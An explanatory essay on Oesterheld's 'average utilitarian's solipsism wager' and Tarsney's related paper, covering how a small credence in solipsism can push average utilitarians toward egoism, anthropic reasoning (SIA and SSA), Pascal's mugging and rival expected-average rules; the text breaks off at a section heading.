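# Oesterheld's "The average utilitarian's solipsism wager"

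## The 2017 post and the ideas it rests on

In March 2017, the decision theory researcher Caspar Oesterheld argued in a short blog post that anyone who wants to raise the average welfare of all beings should act largely as if theirs were the only mind. Their choices would affect the average far more if they were alone than if billions of other beings existed, so even a small chance of being alone can determine what they should do.

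The post, "The average utilitarian's solipsism wager", combines population ethics and decision theory. Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares worlds with different numbers of people. Decision theory is the study of rational choice, especially under uncertainty. The philosopher Christian Tarsney independently reached the same result and worked it out in detail in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* (2021).

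### Average and total welfare

An axiology is a theory of which possible worlds are better than others. The two best-known axiologies in population ethics both rank worlds by the lifetime welfare of their welfare subjects, the beings whose lives can go well or badly for them. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), define total utilitarianism as the view that a world is as good as the sum of the welfare in it. Average utilitarianism is the view that a world is as good as that sum divided by the number of welfare subjects.

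The count covers the whole history of the world, so it includes a medieval peasant, a child of the 23rd century and, if mice have welfare, a field mouse. There are other ways to take the average (the philosopher Thomas Hurka distinguished about a dozen in 1982), but Tarsney and Thomas find this one the most plausible. From here on, "average utilitarianism" means this version.

Total and average utilitarianism always rank two worlds the same way if the worlds have the same number of subjects, but they can disagree if the numbers differ. Suppose one world has ten billion people with 100 units of welfare each, and another has ten trillion people with one unit each, whose lives are barely worth living. The totals are one trillion and ten trillion, so a total utilitarian has to prefer the second world. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called the general result the Repugnant Conclusion: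 for any population of happy people, there is some larger population with lives barely worth living whose existence would be better. An average utilitarian compares 100 with one and prefers the first world.

That escape is a large part of the average view's appeal. Crooked Timber's *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023) argues for the view with the example of a family deciding whether to have another child. If the parents have the child, it gets the same weight as everyone else. If they do not, only the existing members count, because it makes no sense to give weight to a child who does not exist. So if all the existing members would be better off without the birth, the family should not have the child. The blogger concludes from this that the best social order is the one with the highest average utility. The example does not fully support that conclusion, because it covers only cases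 in which the existing members gain from the smaller family. The average can also be higher because a person with a good but below-average life never exists, in which case nobody gains.

Average utilitarianism can also be derived from self-interest. Suppose people must choose between societies from behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing who they will turn out to be. If each has an equal chance of being any member of the chosen society, a chooser's expected welfare is that society's average, so a selfish chooser will pick the society with the highest average. Tarsney counts this among the view's virtues and calls this version of the veil "particularly natural". This version assumes that the chooser is certain to exist. If the chooser could instead be any one of a fixed pool of possible people, and never existing counts as zero welfare, a larger population raises the chance of existing, and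 a selfish chooser will pick the society with the highest total welfare.

Tarsney and Thomas describe average utilitarianism as "often discussed but rarely endorsed", and name as defenders the ecologist Garrett Hardin, the economist John Harsanyi and, more recently, Michael Pressman. John Stuart Mill may also have been one, though the textual evidence is inconclusive. A long-standing objection is that the view makes the value of a new life depend on people whom that life never affects. A life of modest well-being today would raise the average if the ancient Egyptians were miserable but lower it if they flourished. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, a reply to the philosopher Grill, treats this "Egyptology" objection as the main problem Grill wants to avoid. In *Sum of Averages*, Grill proposes valuing high average well-being at each time, for all future times.

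Average utilitarianism avoids the original Repugnant Conclusion but still implies a similar one. A commenter on *Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney*, a forum post defending the view, starts from a world of a million people at minus 100 units each, whose lives are worse than not existing. Adding a million very happy people at 50 units each would raise the average to minus 25. Adding three million people whose lives are only just worth living would instead raise it slightly above minus 25, so an average utilitarian has to prefer adding the three million.

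### Uncertainty and the hypothesis of being alone

Unlike these objections, the wager involves uncertainty. People seldom know which world their choice will bring about, so the wager needs more than an axiology.

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a hypothesis. The expected value of an option is the sum of its values in each possible case, each multiplied by the credence in that case. An option with a 30% chance of producing ten units of value and a 70% chance of producing nothing has an expected value of three. In standard decision theory, the rational choice is the option with the highest expected value, so this option is better than a guaranteed two units. An average utilitarian who follows that rule maximises expected average welfare.

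Solipsism is the hypothesis that only one's own mind exists and that the apparent external world, including other people, is a product of that mind. Realism here means the opposing hypothesis, that the external world and other minds exist. Some philosophers use "solipsism" for a weaker claim about knowledge. *Epistemological Solipsism as a Route to External World Skepticism*, for example, is about whether anyone can know that other minds exist. Many other minds could exist even if no one could know it. The wager uses the first sense because it depends on how many minds exist.

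The wager does not strictly require the outside world to be an illusion. An average utilitarian divides total welfare by the number of welfare subjects, and that number would also be one in a physical universe where every other body moved and talked but felt nothing. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously has a further reason to give some credence to being the only subject.

### What makes an argument a wager

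A householder can sensibly test the smoke alarm every month while believing that a fire tonight is very unlikely. The chance may be one in a hundred thousand, and testing the alarm doesn't raise it. But a working alarm could save a life if there is a fire, and the test wastes only a minute if there isn't.

A wager is an argument for acting on a hypothesis because more is at stake if it is true, without claiming that the hypothesis is more probable. A hypothesis's practical weight, or how much it counts in a decision, is its credence multiplied by those stakes. A hypothesis with a credence of one in a thousand and stakes a million times higher than its rival's has about a thousand times the rival's practical weight. The person acting on it can still believe that it is almost certainly false. Pascal's wager for belief in God is the famous example.

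Philosophers have built other arguments on this pattern. Joe Carlsmith describes, and rejects, a "realist's wager" about ethics (a different realism from the one above). Its supporters doubt that there are mind-independent facts about what people ought to do, but they act as if there were, because they think almost everything that matters would matter only in that case. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, which Oesterheld wrote with MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, concerns an altruist torn between two decision theories. On causal decision theory, an act is as good as its expected effects, and on evidential decision theory, it is as good as the outcomes it is evidence for. They argue that when the stakes are higher under the evidential theory, the altruist should follow it as a hedge, even if the altruist thinks the causal theory is significantly more likely to be right.

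The agent in those two wagers is unsure about norms, whereas the average utilitarian in Oesterheld's post can be quite sure about norms and unsure only about the factual question of how many minds there are.

### The post and its discovery by Tarsney

Oesterheld published the post on a personal blog, *The Universe from an Intentional Stance*, on 15 March 2017, according to the date in its web address. *A comprehensive list of decision theories* appeared on the same blog in June 2017. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, a forum post, describes Oesterheld as a researcher on decision theory at the Foundational Research Institute.

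Tarsney came across the post while revising the 2021 paper and acknowledged it in a footnote, writing that the weakness in average utilitarianism "has been noticed once before", in Oesterheld's "short blog post". Tarsney calls the weakness solipsistic swamping, meaning that a tiny credence in solipsism settles what the agent should do. Tarsney knew of no other earlier discussion, and of none that extended the problem to other axiologies, as the 2021 paper does.

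The dates fit this account of two separate discoveries. Tarsney's bibliography lists 20 March 2021 as the date he accessed the post. *Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney* cites Tarsney's paper with the year 2020, which suggests that a version was circulating before he accessed the post on that date. The final text appeared in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* on 26 September 2021.

Later writers do not always credit both Oesterheld and Tarsney. The forum author who tried to save average utilitarianism writes that Tarsney "discovered" the effect and does not mention Oesterheld. That author's reply concerns what a person may infer from the fact that they exist, which bears on the credence in solipsism. In April 2023 the commenter MichaelStJules grouped Oesterheld's post with Tarsney's paper and a 2022 piece by Derek Shiller as "solipsistic wagers for egoism". The comment was a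 reply to LNE's *Weighing in solipsism* (2023), a forum thread about how an altruist should act with a 50% credence in being the only conscious being. According to the comment, all three wagers work because the value of helping one more being shrinks as the number of others grows, until with billions of conscious beings it is tiny compared with the value of helping oneself in a world of one.

### Four premises and a world of ten

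The layout below is a reconstruction from Tarsney's paper, and nobody should read its wording back into Oesterheld's post.

1. A world is as good as the average lifetime welfare of all its welfare subjects.
2. An agent should choose the option with the highest expected value.
3. The agent's credence in solipsism should not be absurdly small.
4. If realism is true, the number of welfare subjects is enormous.

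The conclusion is that the agent should mostly benefit themselves.

In a world of ten people with five units of welfare each, giving one person an extra unit raises the total from 50 to 51 and the average from 5 to 5.1. In a world with a single inhabitant, also at five units, the same extra unit raises the average from 5 to 6. The benefit is the same size and feels the same to the person who gets it, but an average utilitarian counts it ten times as much in the second world. A total utilitarian counts it as a gain of one unit in both.

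Disputes between the average and total views usually concern choices that change how many people there will be. In this example, the population of each world is fixed, but the agent does not know which of the two worlds is real, and that uncertainty is enough for the two views to imply different choices.

Suppose the agent is 99% confident of living in the world of ten people and 1% confident of being alone. Taking one unit for themselves adds 0.1 to the average if the others are real and 1 if they are not, for an expected gain of 0.109. Giving two units to someone else adds 0.2 if the others are real and nothing if they are not, because nobody receives the gift. The expected gain from giving is 0.198, so the agent should be generous. With only ten people in the world, a 1% credence in solipsism is too small to change that choice.

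If there are ten billion people instead of ten and the credences stay the same, a unit for oneself still has an expected gain of about 0.01, because it still adds 1 to the average if solipsism is true. Two units for someone else now raise the expected average by only about two ten-billionths. To match the single selfish unit, the agent would have to provide others with roughly a hundred million units. The larger the population, the smaller a credence in solipsism has to be before the agent can ignore it. A credence of one in a million is negligible in a world of a hundred subjects, but it would decide the agent's choice in a world of a trillion.

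A 1% credence in solipsism makes little difference to what a total utilitarian should do. A unit of welfare for oneself counts in full whether or not anyone else exists, while a unit for another person is worth 0.99 in expectation. The agent should therefore favour their own interests by about 1%, however many people there are. *Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney* makes the same comparison in general form, using a total utilitarian called Tom who ends up valuing his own welfare only slightly more than other people's.

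The conclusion needs the word "mostly" because the welfare of others still has some practical weight, and an agent who could help enough of them by a large enough amount should do so. The agent is also selfish only in conduct. It wants the average to be as high as possible and doesn't care whose welfare raises it, which is why Tarsney calls the result an "impartially motivated" egoism. How selfishly the agent should act depends heavily on the size of the population, and ten billion is a very low figure. Tarsney also counts the dead and the animals, and works with a population of 10¹⁸.

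## How probable solipsism is, and whether existing counts against it

The wager works only if a person's credence in solipsism should not be absurdly small. In *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, Tarsney takes "absurdly small" to mean less than one in a billion, and argues that a reasonable credence lies between that and one in a hundred. Because nobody can observe how often solipsism is true, Tarsney divides credence among the possibilities and checks whether the shares look sensible.

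### From modesty to a number

The first step is to limit confidence in the common-sense picture of the world. People have little to go on in basic metaphysics, experts disagree about it, and humans tend to be overconfident. So nobody should be more than 90% sure that this picture is basically right, which leaves at least a 10% chance that it is fundamentally wrong. Much of that 10% should go to possibilities that no one has thought of, but giving them more than nine-tenths of it would again be overconfident. That leaves at least 1% for the radical alternatives that philosophers already know about.

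Solipsism is one of these, and Tarsney thinks it deserves a fair share of the 1%. No known alternative seems many orders of magnitude more probable, and there don't seem to be thousands or millions of others about as plausible. If a thousand hypotheses split the 1% equally, each would get 10⁻⁵, and if a million did, each would get 10⁻⁸, which is still above the proposed minimum of 10⁻⁹.

Solipsism also has some philosophical merits. It is simple and assumes that very little exists. It follows naturally from old arguments for doubting the external world, such as those of Descartes and Berkeley, unless something like God is added to restore that world. It also answers the question "Why am I me?", since nobody else would exist. Few philosophers have endorsed it outright, but Tarsney considers this weak evidence against it. A true solipsist has little reason to publish, and if other people are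 imaginary, there is no reason to expect them to say that solipsism is true.

Tarsney also ran a social media survey with 32 respondents. Among those who gave a single number, answers ranged from 0 to 50%, with a median of 1% and a mean of about 10%. A few people gave ranges, and including the low ends of those ranges reduces the median to one in a million. Tarsney calls the survey "extremely unscientific". Respondents had no incentive to answer carefully, and it would be hard to give them one because nobody could ever settle a bet on solipsism. Some may have used "1%" just to mean "very unlikely". Since a few more answers lower the median ten-thousandfold, the survey can't support a precise figure, though both medians are far above one in a billion.

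Arguing that the credence in solipsism should not be zero is easier than setting a minimum for it. In *The Noonday Argument*, Lacki (2021) imagines someone whose perceptions melt away, leaving them as an isolated brain in a tiny collapsing cosmos. That person would want to be able to take solipsism seriously, but couldn't if they had started with a credence of exactly zero, because no evidence can raise it. Enough evidence could raise a credence of 10⁻³⁰, however, so the example doesn't support a minimum of 10⁻⁹.

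Tarsney's minimum depends on how one lists the alternatives. Solipsism can count as one hypothesis or as a great many, one for each life that a lone mind might dream up. In most of those lives, the dreamer would not keep meeting strangers who speak languages the dreamer doesn't know and prove theorems the dreamer can't follow. Realism explains such experiences much better, which is a reason to go below 10⁻⁹. But this reason doesn't apply if solipsism means that other people have bodies but no experiences, because that world would look exactly like the ordinary one. Lacki notes that one could believe this without giving up physicalism, the view that everything is physical, just by supposing that consciousness comes from some quirk of one's own brain. A credence of 10⁻⁹ is therefore a defensible guess, but modesty alone doesn't rule out a lower one.

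A somewhat lower credence in solipsism might not help average utilitarianism. If realism would mean 10¹⁸ welfare subjects, then Ava, the average utilitarian in Tarsney's main example, should choose one unit of welfare for herself over a million for others whenever her credence in solipsism is above about 10⁻¹². A million units shared among 10¹⁸ subjects raise the average by only that much, while one unit raises it by 1 if she is alone. *Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney* points out that an ordinary argument against solipsism would help only temporarily. If people later found large alien civilisations, or learned that grass is sentient, the average utilitarian would have to go back to egoism. Average utilitarianism needs an argument against solipsism that grows stronger as the population grows, and the post claims that one's own existence provides one.

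### What existing is evidence of

Suppose God flipped a fair coin at the beginning of the universe. On heads, God created one planet with a civilisation. On tails, God created 99 such planets, all equally populated and too far apart to detect one another. What credence should someone on one of these planets give to tails?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), one reasons as if one were a random member of the observers who actually exist. Observers would exist either way, so existing is no evidence for heads or tails, and the credence in tails stays at 50%. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), one reasons as if one were a random member of all the observers who might exist. Of the 100 civilisations that might exist, 99 are in the tails universe, so the credence in tails is 99%.

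The rules also give different credences after further information. Suppose the person learns that this is planet 1, which exists however the coin lands. On SSA, being on planet 1 was certain given heads and had a chance of one in 99 given tails, so the credence in heads rises to 99%. On SIA, this information exactly cancels the earlier shift towards tails, and the credence in heads returns to 50%.

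The forum reply puts solipsism in the place of heads and realism in the place of tails. Let c be the credence in solipsism before one takes one's own existence into account, and N the number of welfare subjects if realism is true. The odds of solipsism against realism start at c to (1 − c). SIA divides them by N, making them c to (1 − c)N. But a unit of welfare raises the average by 1 if solipsism is true and by only 1/N if realism is, so the average view multiplies the relative stakes by N. Weighting each gain by these odds gives:

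- one unit for oneself: c × 1 + (1 − c)N × 1/N = 1
- B units for others: (1 − c)N × B/N = (1 − c)B

Because N cancels out, the agent should help others whenever B exceeds 1/(1 − c), which is about 1.01 for a prior credence of 1%. A total utilitarian has the same mild preference for themselves without anthropic reasoning, and no discovery about aliens or grass would change it. *Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney* suggests that the cancellation is so elegant that it might even be evidence for SIA.

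### Whose mind would be the only one

A commenter on the post asked whether c was the credence that only one mind exists or the credence that only one's own mind exists. Whether the reply works depends on which of these c means.

The reason is easiest to see in the best-known objection to SIA, Nick Bostrom's case of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between two equally well-supported theories, one on which the universe contains a trillion observers and one on which it contains a trillion trillion. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the larger universe is a trillion times more likely. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, remarks that the philosopher's argument fails if each universe would contain only one such philosopher. The philosopher is a trillion times more likely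 to exist in the larger universe, but this is cancelled out by being a trillion times less likely to be the one presumptuous philosopher there.

Carlsmith's *A Stranger Priority?* (2022) defines SIA so that one's credence in a world increases in proportion to the number of observers in it who have exactly one's own evidence. Observers who can tell that they are somebody else do not affect this credence.

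Ava can rule out being almost any of the 10¹⁸ subjects in her world, since most are wild mammals that died long ago. If realism is true, presumably one subject has exactly her memories and experiences. If solipsism means that only Ava exists, with those same memories and experiences, then one subject has them under solipsism too. SIA therefore gives her no reason to change her credence in solipsism. If she started with Tarsney's minimum of 10⁻⁹, it stays there and she should still be selfish.

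The division by N applies again if the hypothesis is that exactly one mind exists and it could have been anyone's. That mind might have been a medieval peasant's or a shrew's, and it had only one chance in N of being Ava's. Her existence is then strong evidence for realism, under which everyone is certain to exist.

The same question matters even more on SSA. Lacki compares finding oneself to be a particular person to learning that one is on planet 1, because being that person is certain if nobody else exists but very improbable if one is a random draw from everyone who ever lived. Lacki counts only humans, about 10¹¹ so far, and starts from a credence in solipsism of 10⁻⁹. SSA multiplies the odds by 10¹¹, which brings the credence to 99%. If the random draw is from moments of experience instead of people, the most likely hypothesis is that only one's present moment exists.

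Lacki considers solipsism an unacceptable conclusion and rejects unrestricted reasoning from one's own typicality because it leads to solipsism. Carlsmith also counts the strong shift towards solipsism as an objection to SSA, though a minor one compared with the others.

Lacki also describes a way to keep SSA without the shift, by specifying which mind would be the only one. Suppose that A and B are the only possible observers. In a small world, either A or B exists alone, and in a large world they both exist. When A notices that A exists, A can rule out half of the small-world possibilities. SSA also halves the credence in the large world, because A is only one of its two observers. The relative credence in small and large worlds therefore stays the same.

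If Ava starts with a credence in solipsism of 10⁻⁹, and realism would mean 10¹⁸ subjects, she ends up with one of these credences:

| Rule | The lone mind had to be Ava's | The lone mind could have been any of the 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ |
| SSA | almost 1 | 10⁻⁹ |

Only 10⁻²⁷ is below Ava's threshold of 10⁻¹², so the forum reply needs both SIA and the assumption that the lone mind could have been anyone's. That assumption is natural if Ava sets her credence without knowing who she is, since nothing then singles her out. But Tarsney defines solipsism as the claim that only I exist, and the modesty argument is about what people should believe given everything they know, including who they are. If 10⁻⁹ is the minimum credence given all that knowledge, SIA provides no reason to lower it. A commenter on *Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney* reads Tarsney this way, arguing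 that the credence should have some lower bound that doesn't depend on how many individuals there might be.

### Infinitely many people

SIA has another consequence that is awkward for the average view. If a world with more observers like oneself is always more probable, other things being equal, a world with infinitely many should be more probable than any finite one. The same commenter showed that the forum argument works as well against any finite population as against a population of one, so credence in an infinite population must be 1. Carlsmith agrees that the best version of SIA probably implies this certainty, and considers it a real problem. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, a defence of SIA published in *Synthese*, accepts the even stronger conclusion that SIA gives strong reason to think every possible person exists. It points out that some philosophers,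 such as David Lewis, believe this for other reasons. Lewis held that every possible world is as real as this one.

No finite gift can change the average welfare of infinitely many people, if they have an average at all. An average utilitarian who was certain of an infinite population would therefore have no reason to be either generous or selfish. Another commenter suggested averaging only over the people one can affect, but noticed that this would also change the calculation for finite worlds. With so few people in the average, the threat from solipsism might never arise, in which case SIA would not be needed.

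Someone who isn't certain that the world is infinite could ignore the infinite worlds, where nothing they do affects the average, and decide by the finite ones. But to give finite worlds any probability they would have to doubt SIA, and that doubt would also make the wager apply again.

### How much doubt about SIA is too much

The case for SIA rests largely on the consequences of rejecting it. The best-known example is the Doomsday argument, the inference from one's early place in history that humanity will probably die out soon. Carlsmith illustrates it with two hypotheses. On "doom soon", about 200 billion humans will ever live, and on "doom later", 200 trillion. Suppose ordinary evidence about wars and pandemics supports a 10% credence in doom soon. On SSA, being among the first 200 billion is a thousand times more probable given doom soon than given doom later, so the credence in doom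 soon rises to about 99%. On SIA, the credence stays at 10%, because the larger population was also a thousand times more likely to include oneself.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that every view except SIA has results of this kind, and that some are much harder to accept. In one example, a device will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47, and otherwise an enormous number of people will live in the future. Without SIA, people living before the draw should expect a 47, whereas with SIA they should give it the usual chance of one in 50.

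Those are good reasons to prefer SIA, but not to be certain of it. The *Synthese* article itself says nobody should be certain, given how much philosophers disagree. The uncertainty matters because, as another commenter on the forum post objected, solipsistic swamping returns for anyone with "non-zero credence in a non-SIA view".

The case most favourable to the forum reply is the one in which the lone mind could have been anyone's. Suppose that, in this case, Ava is 90% confident in SIA and 10% in SSA. The simplest way to combine them is to average the credences they recommend, weighted by her confidence in each. Her credence in solipsism is then 0.9 × 10⁻²⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁹, or about 10⁻¹⁰. That is a hundred times her threshold, so she should take the unit for herself.

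"Non-zero" is too strong, though. If Ava's credence in SSA were below one in a thousand, her credence in solipsism would be below 10⁻¹² and she should be generous. This threshold for SSA falls as the population grows, so discovering that grass is sentient could mean she should be selfish after all. The threshold is also far lower if the lone mind had to be hers. SSA then makes solipsism almost certain, so a 10% credence in SSA gives her about a 10% credence in solipsism. Carlsmith uses the same 90/10 split to make the presumptuous philosopher less extreme, but calls this way of combining the theories naive and leaves open what the right way is.

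### Deciding without anthropic probabilities

Armstrong tries to avoid choosing between SSA and SIA. In his anthropic decision theory, agents use the probabilities an outside observer would give and take into account that others in the same position will choose as they do. The right choice then depends on what they value.

Suppose a machine creates one person if a fair coin lands heads and two identical people if it lands tails. Everyone it creates can buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails. A total utilitarian counts the gain on tails twice, because two people get it, and should pay up to about 67p. An average utilitarian counts it once and should pay up to 50p. We would expect the same prices from someone who gave tails the SIA probability of two-thirds and someone who gave it the SSA probability of one-half. On this theory, average utilitarians choose as if they accepted SSA.

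They also choose as if they accepted the Doomsday argument. Suppose that an event X, with probability p, would ensure humanity's survival. If X happens, there will be Ω humans in total, and if it doesn't, there will be a smaller number, ω. A second event, Y, has the same probability but no connection with survival. The agent can have a coupon that pays £1 if X happens or one that pays £1 if Y happens. To an average utilitarian, the expected values are:

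- the X coupon: p/Ω
- the Y coupon: p[p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω]

The Y coupon is always better, because it sometimes pays out when the population is smaller and a pound raises the average more. If p is one-half, ω is 10¹¹ and Ω is 10¹³, the Y coupon is worth about 50 times as much as the X coupon. The agent seems to be betting on extinction while believing that X and Y are equally likely. Armstrong calls this a quirk of what average utilitarians value, and the solipsism wager depends on the same quirk.

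However, if the average also includes a great many bystanders who exist whichever way the coin lands, the average utilitarian's price for the tails coupon rises to nearly 67p, the total utilitarian's price. This exception doesn't apply to solipsism, because if solipsism is true there are no bystanders.

On Armstrong's approach, Ava would use her credence of 10⁻⁹ without dividing it by the size of the population. But she would also have to consider who else was making the same choice. If more than about a thousand other people faced it and were sure to decide as she did, their gifts together would raise the expected average by more than her single unit would, and she should give.

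## Whether to maximise expected value, and what moral uncertainty changes

Anthropic reasoning lets Ava escape the wager only if she accepts SIA and thinks the lone mind could have been anyone's. She can instead question whether she should maximise expected value. With her credence of 10⁻⁹ in solipsism, taking one unit for herself raises expected average welfare by about 10⁻⁹, while giving a million units to others raises it by only about 10⁻¹². Maximising expected value therefore favours taking the unit, even though she is almost certain that giving would do a million times more good.

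### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Pascal argued that people should believe in God because they might gain an infinitely good afterlife. Pascal's mugging is a version of this argument with finite stakes. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) describes a stranger who asks for a little money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. If the victim is too doubtful, the stranger can promise more days. Someone who maximises expected value and puts no limit on the value of happy days will eventually have to pay.

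Tarsney puts solipsistic swamping in the same family but adds that this "serves only to categorize the problem, not to solve it". Solipsistic swamping also differs from the rest of the family in an important way, because the most Ava can gain if solipsism is true is one ordinary unit of welfare. That seems large only because the same unit would raise the average by just 10⁻¹⁸ if realism were true. The ratio between the stakes can grow without limit as the population grows, but the gain can never be better than the best life Ava could have.

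A common response to the mugging is to put an upper limit on value, so that beyond some point further happy days add almost nothing. But if there is a limit to how well one life can go, average welfare already has that limit, and Ava still faces the wager. *Concerns with difference making risk aversion*, a forum post that cites both Oesterheld and Tarsney, warns that bounded value can lead to egoism, because a change in a populous universe already close to the limit counts for much less than the same change in a universe with only one person.

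Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 trades the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living past that night. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "reckless" if it recommends giving up any sure gain for a tiny chance of a large enough one, and "timid" if it permits refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. They prove that every theory is reckless or timid, unless it allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

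The mugging depends on recklessness, whereas the solipsism wager is closer to the problems of timidity. If there is a limit to how good a life can be, the average view is timid about the number of people to help or create. Kosonen gives an example of a problem with timidity from Beckstead and Thomas. One option produces a great many happy lives if humanity's past was great, which is very probable. The other produces a few happy lives if the past was mediocre, which is improbable. If value has an upper limit, the second option can be better, because a world with a great past is already so near the limit that even many more happy lives add little. Ava likewise has to choose a small benefit in an unlikely world over a large benefit in a likely one.

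### Ignoring small probabilities

Another response to the mugging is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Monton defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people who maximise expected utility can, with high probability, needlessly end up "poor and on death's door".

Whether this helps Ava depends on the threshold. Kosonen reports that Buffon, in the 18th century, proposed one in 10,000, which was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day. Condorcet proposed one in 144,768, and Monton suggests one in two quadrillion. Ava's credence of one in a billion is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds but two million times higher than Monton's. A credence of 1% would be above all three.

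The proposal also has costs that have nothing to do with solipsism:

- Suppose a button would give Ava a unit of welfare if solipsism were true and do nothing otherwise. If she treats solipsism as impossible, she has no reason to press it, though pressing could only help. She could use tiny probabilities to break ties, but Kosonen shows that similar failures return in more complicated cases.
- Any possibility falls below the threshold if one describes it in enough detail. That includes every detailed version of realism.
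- Many people may each have a tiny chance of stopping an asteroid. If they all ignore their own chance, the asteroid hits, even though together they would almost certainly have stopped it.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post inspired by Beckstead and Thomas, takes the more relaxed view that people can sometimes set decision theory aside where it gives bad results, without being irrational. But according to the post's full title, decision theory breaks down when "values are huge", and none of the values in Ava's choice are huge.

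Tarsney replies that a small population need not be improbable. An average utilitarian who is 99% confident that there will be at least 10⁵⁰ welfare subjects, and 1% confident that there will be only 10²⁰, should still base nearly every choice on the smaller number, because nobody can reasonably ignore a 1% chance. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord similarly argue, about the mugging, that any repair to expected value theory should be confined to extreme cases, because the theory explains very well why people insure their homes against losses with a probability below 1%. A repair that narrow might remove solipsism from Ava's calculation, but she would still have to base nearly every choice on the smallest population she considers reasonably likely.

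### Special rules for the average view

Average utilitarians could instead keep all the probabilities and combine them differently. Tarsney discusses a rule suggested by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, which divides expected total welfare by expected population size. For Ava, the expected population is about 10¹⁸ whichever option she chooses. Giving has an expected total of about a million units, so it scores 10⁻¹², while taking the unit for herself scores 10⁻¹⁸, so under this rule she should give. Whenever a choice doesn't affect how many subjects exist, the rule ranks the options as total utilitarianism does, because it divides every expected total by the same number.

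The trouble starts when the options lead to different populations. Tarsney gives an example with two lotteries and two equally likely states of the world:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected total ÷ expected population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 1 person at 10 | 9 people at 20 | 95 ÷ 5 = 19 |
| Lottery 2 | 9 people at 11 | 1 person at 21 | 60 ÷ 5 = 12 |

Lottery 2 has the higher average in both states, 11 against 10 and 21 against 20. An average utilitarian therefore knows that it will turn out better, but Thomas's rule gives Lottery 1 the higher score because most of its possible people live in the state where lives go well. The rule violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if its outcome is better in every state. This is a serious defect in a rule meant for average utilitarians, since no information about the state could make Lottery 1 the right choice for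 them.

Maximising expected average welfare satisfies statewise dominance, but it can be worse for everyone affected. Gustafsson and Spears (2023) show this in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, using an example with two people, Ann and Bob, and two equally likely states. Ann exists only in state 1.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7 | (1 + 7) ÷ 2 = 4 |
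| Prospect B | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1 | (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3 |

The choice makes no difference to Ann. Bob has an even chance of welfare 1 or 7 under A and of 1 or 9 under B, so B is better for him. Yet A has the higher expected average, because Bob's welfare counts in full when he is alone and only half as much when Ann exists. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023), a more technical paper on the same example, notes that an egalitarian might accept the loss to Bob because A makes Ann and Bob equal in state 1. An average utilitarian can't defend A this way, since the average view gives no weight to equality.

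Gustafsson and Spears's objection applies directly to solipsism, though they do not discuss it. Suppose Ava can have either one unit for herself if solipsism is true or a million units for herself if realism is true, and nobody else is affected. The expected gains in the average are again 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹². To maximise the expected average, she has to give up an almost certain million units for a one-in-a-billion chance of one unit. That choice is terrible for her and benefits no one else, so "egoism" is a slightly misleading name for the behaviour the wager leads to.

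Gustafsson and Spears also consider a rival rule, which the economist Harsanyi seems to have defended in correspondence. It takes each possible person's expected welfare, given that the person exists, and averages it over all possible people. This rule would also make Ava generous, because her million units would go to people who are certain to receive them if they exist. But it also violates statewise dominance. Their example has two equally likely states. Under the first option, Ann and Bob both have 5 in the first state, and Bob exists alone with 1 in the second. Under the second option, Ann exists alone with 6 in the first state, and they both have 2 in the second. The second option has the higher average in each state, but under the rule it scores 3 and the first option scores 4.

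### Averaging only over the future

What Tarsney and Thomas call a causal domain restriction is a more precise version of the suggestion, raised earlier about infinite populations, that one should average only over the people one can affect. Under this restriction, agents consider only the welfare subjects in their future light cone, the region that light leaving them now could reach. The average then excludes dead mammals and distant aliens.

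Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the appealing idea that people should make the world as a whole better. It also puts agents with identical values and information in conflict. Suppose an earlier agent must create either one person at welfare 0, who dies before a later agent chooses, or one person at −1, who will live in the later agent's future. The later agent then creates either three people at 5 or one at 6.

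If the earlier agent creates the person at 0, the later one considers only the new people and creates the one at 6. The earlier agent, who still counts the person at 0, gets an average of 3. If the earlier agent creates the person at −1, the later one creates the three people at 5 to dilute that bad life, and the average is 3.5. The earlier agent therefore creates the worse life. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5 to this outcome, since that gives averages of 3.75 for the earlier agent and 5 for the later one.

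The restriction weakens the wager but doesn't remove it, because the remaining population is still large. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that perhaps 10¹³ mammals, or 10¹⁶ vertebrates, will live in the next century, and that most human choices will barely affect their numbers or living conditions. With 10¹³ subjects, Ava should give away the million units, but she should still count her own welfare about ten thousand times as heavily as anyone else's. With 10¹⁶, she should keep the single unit.

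### Tarsney's three options

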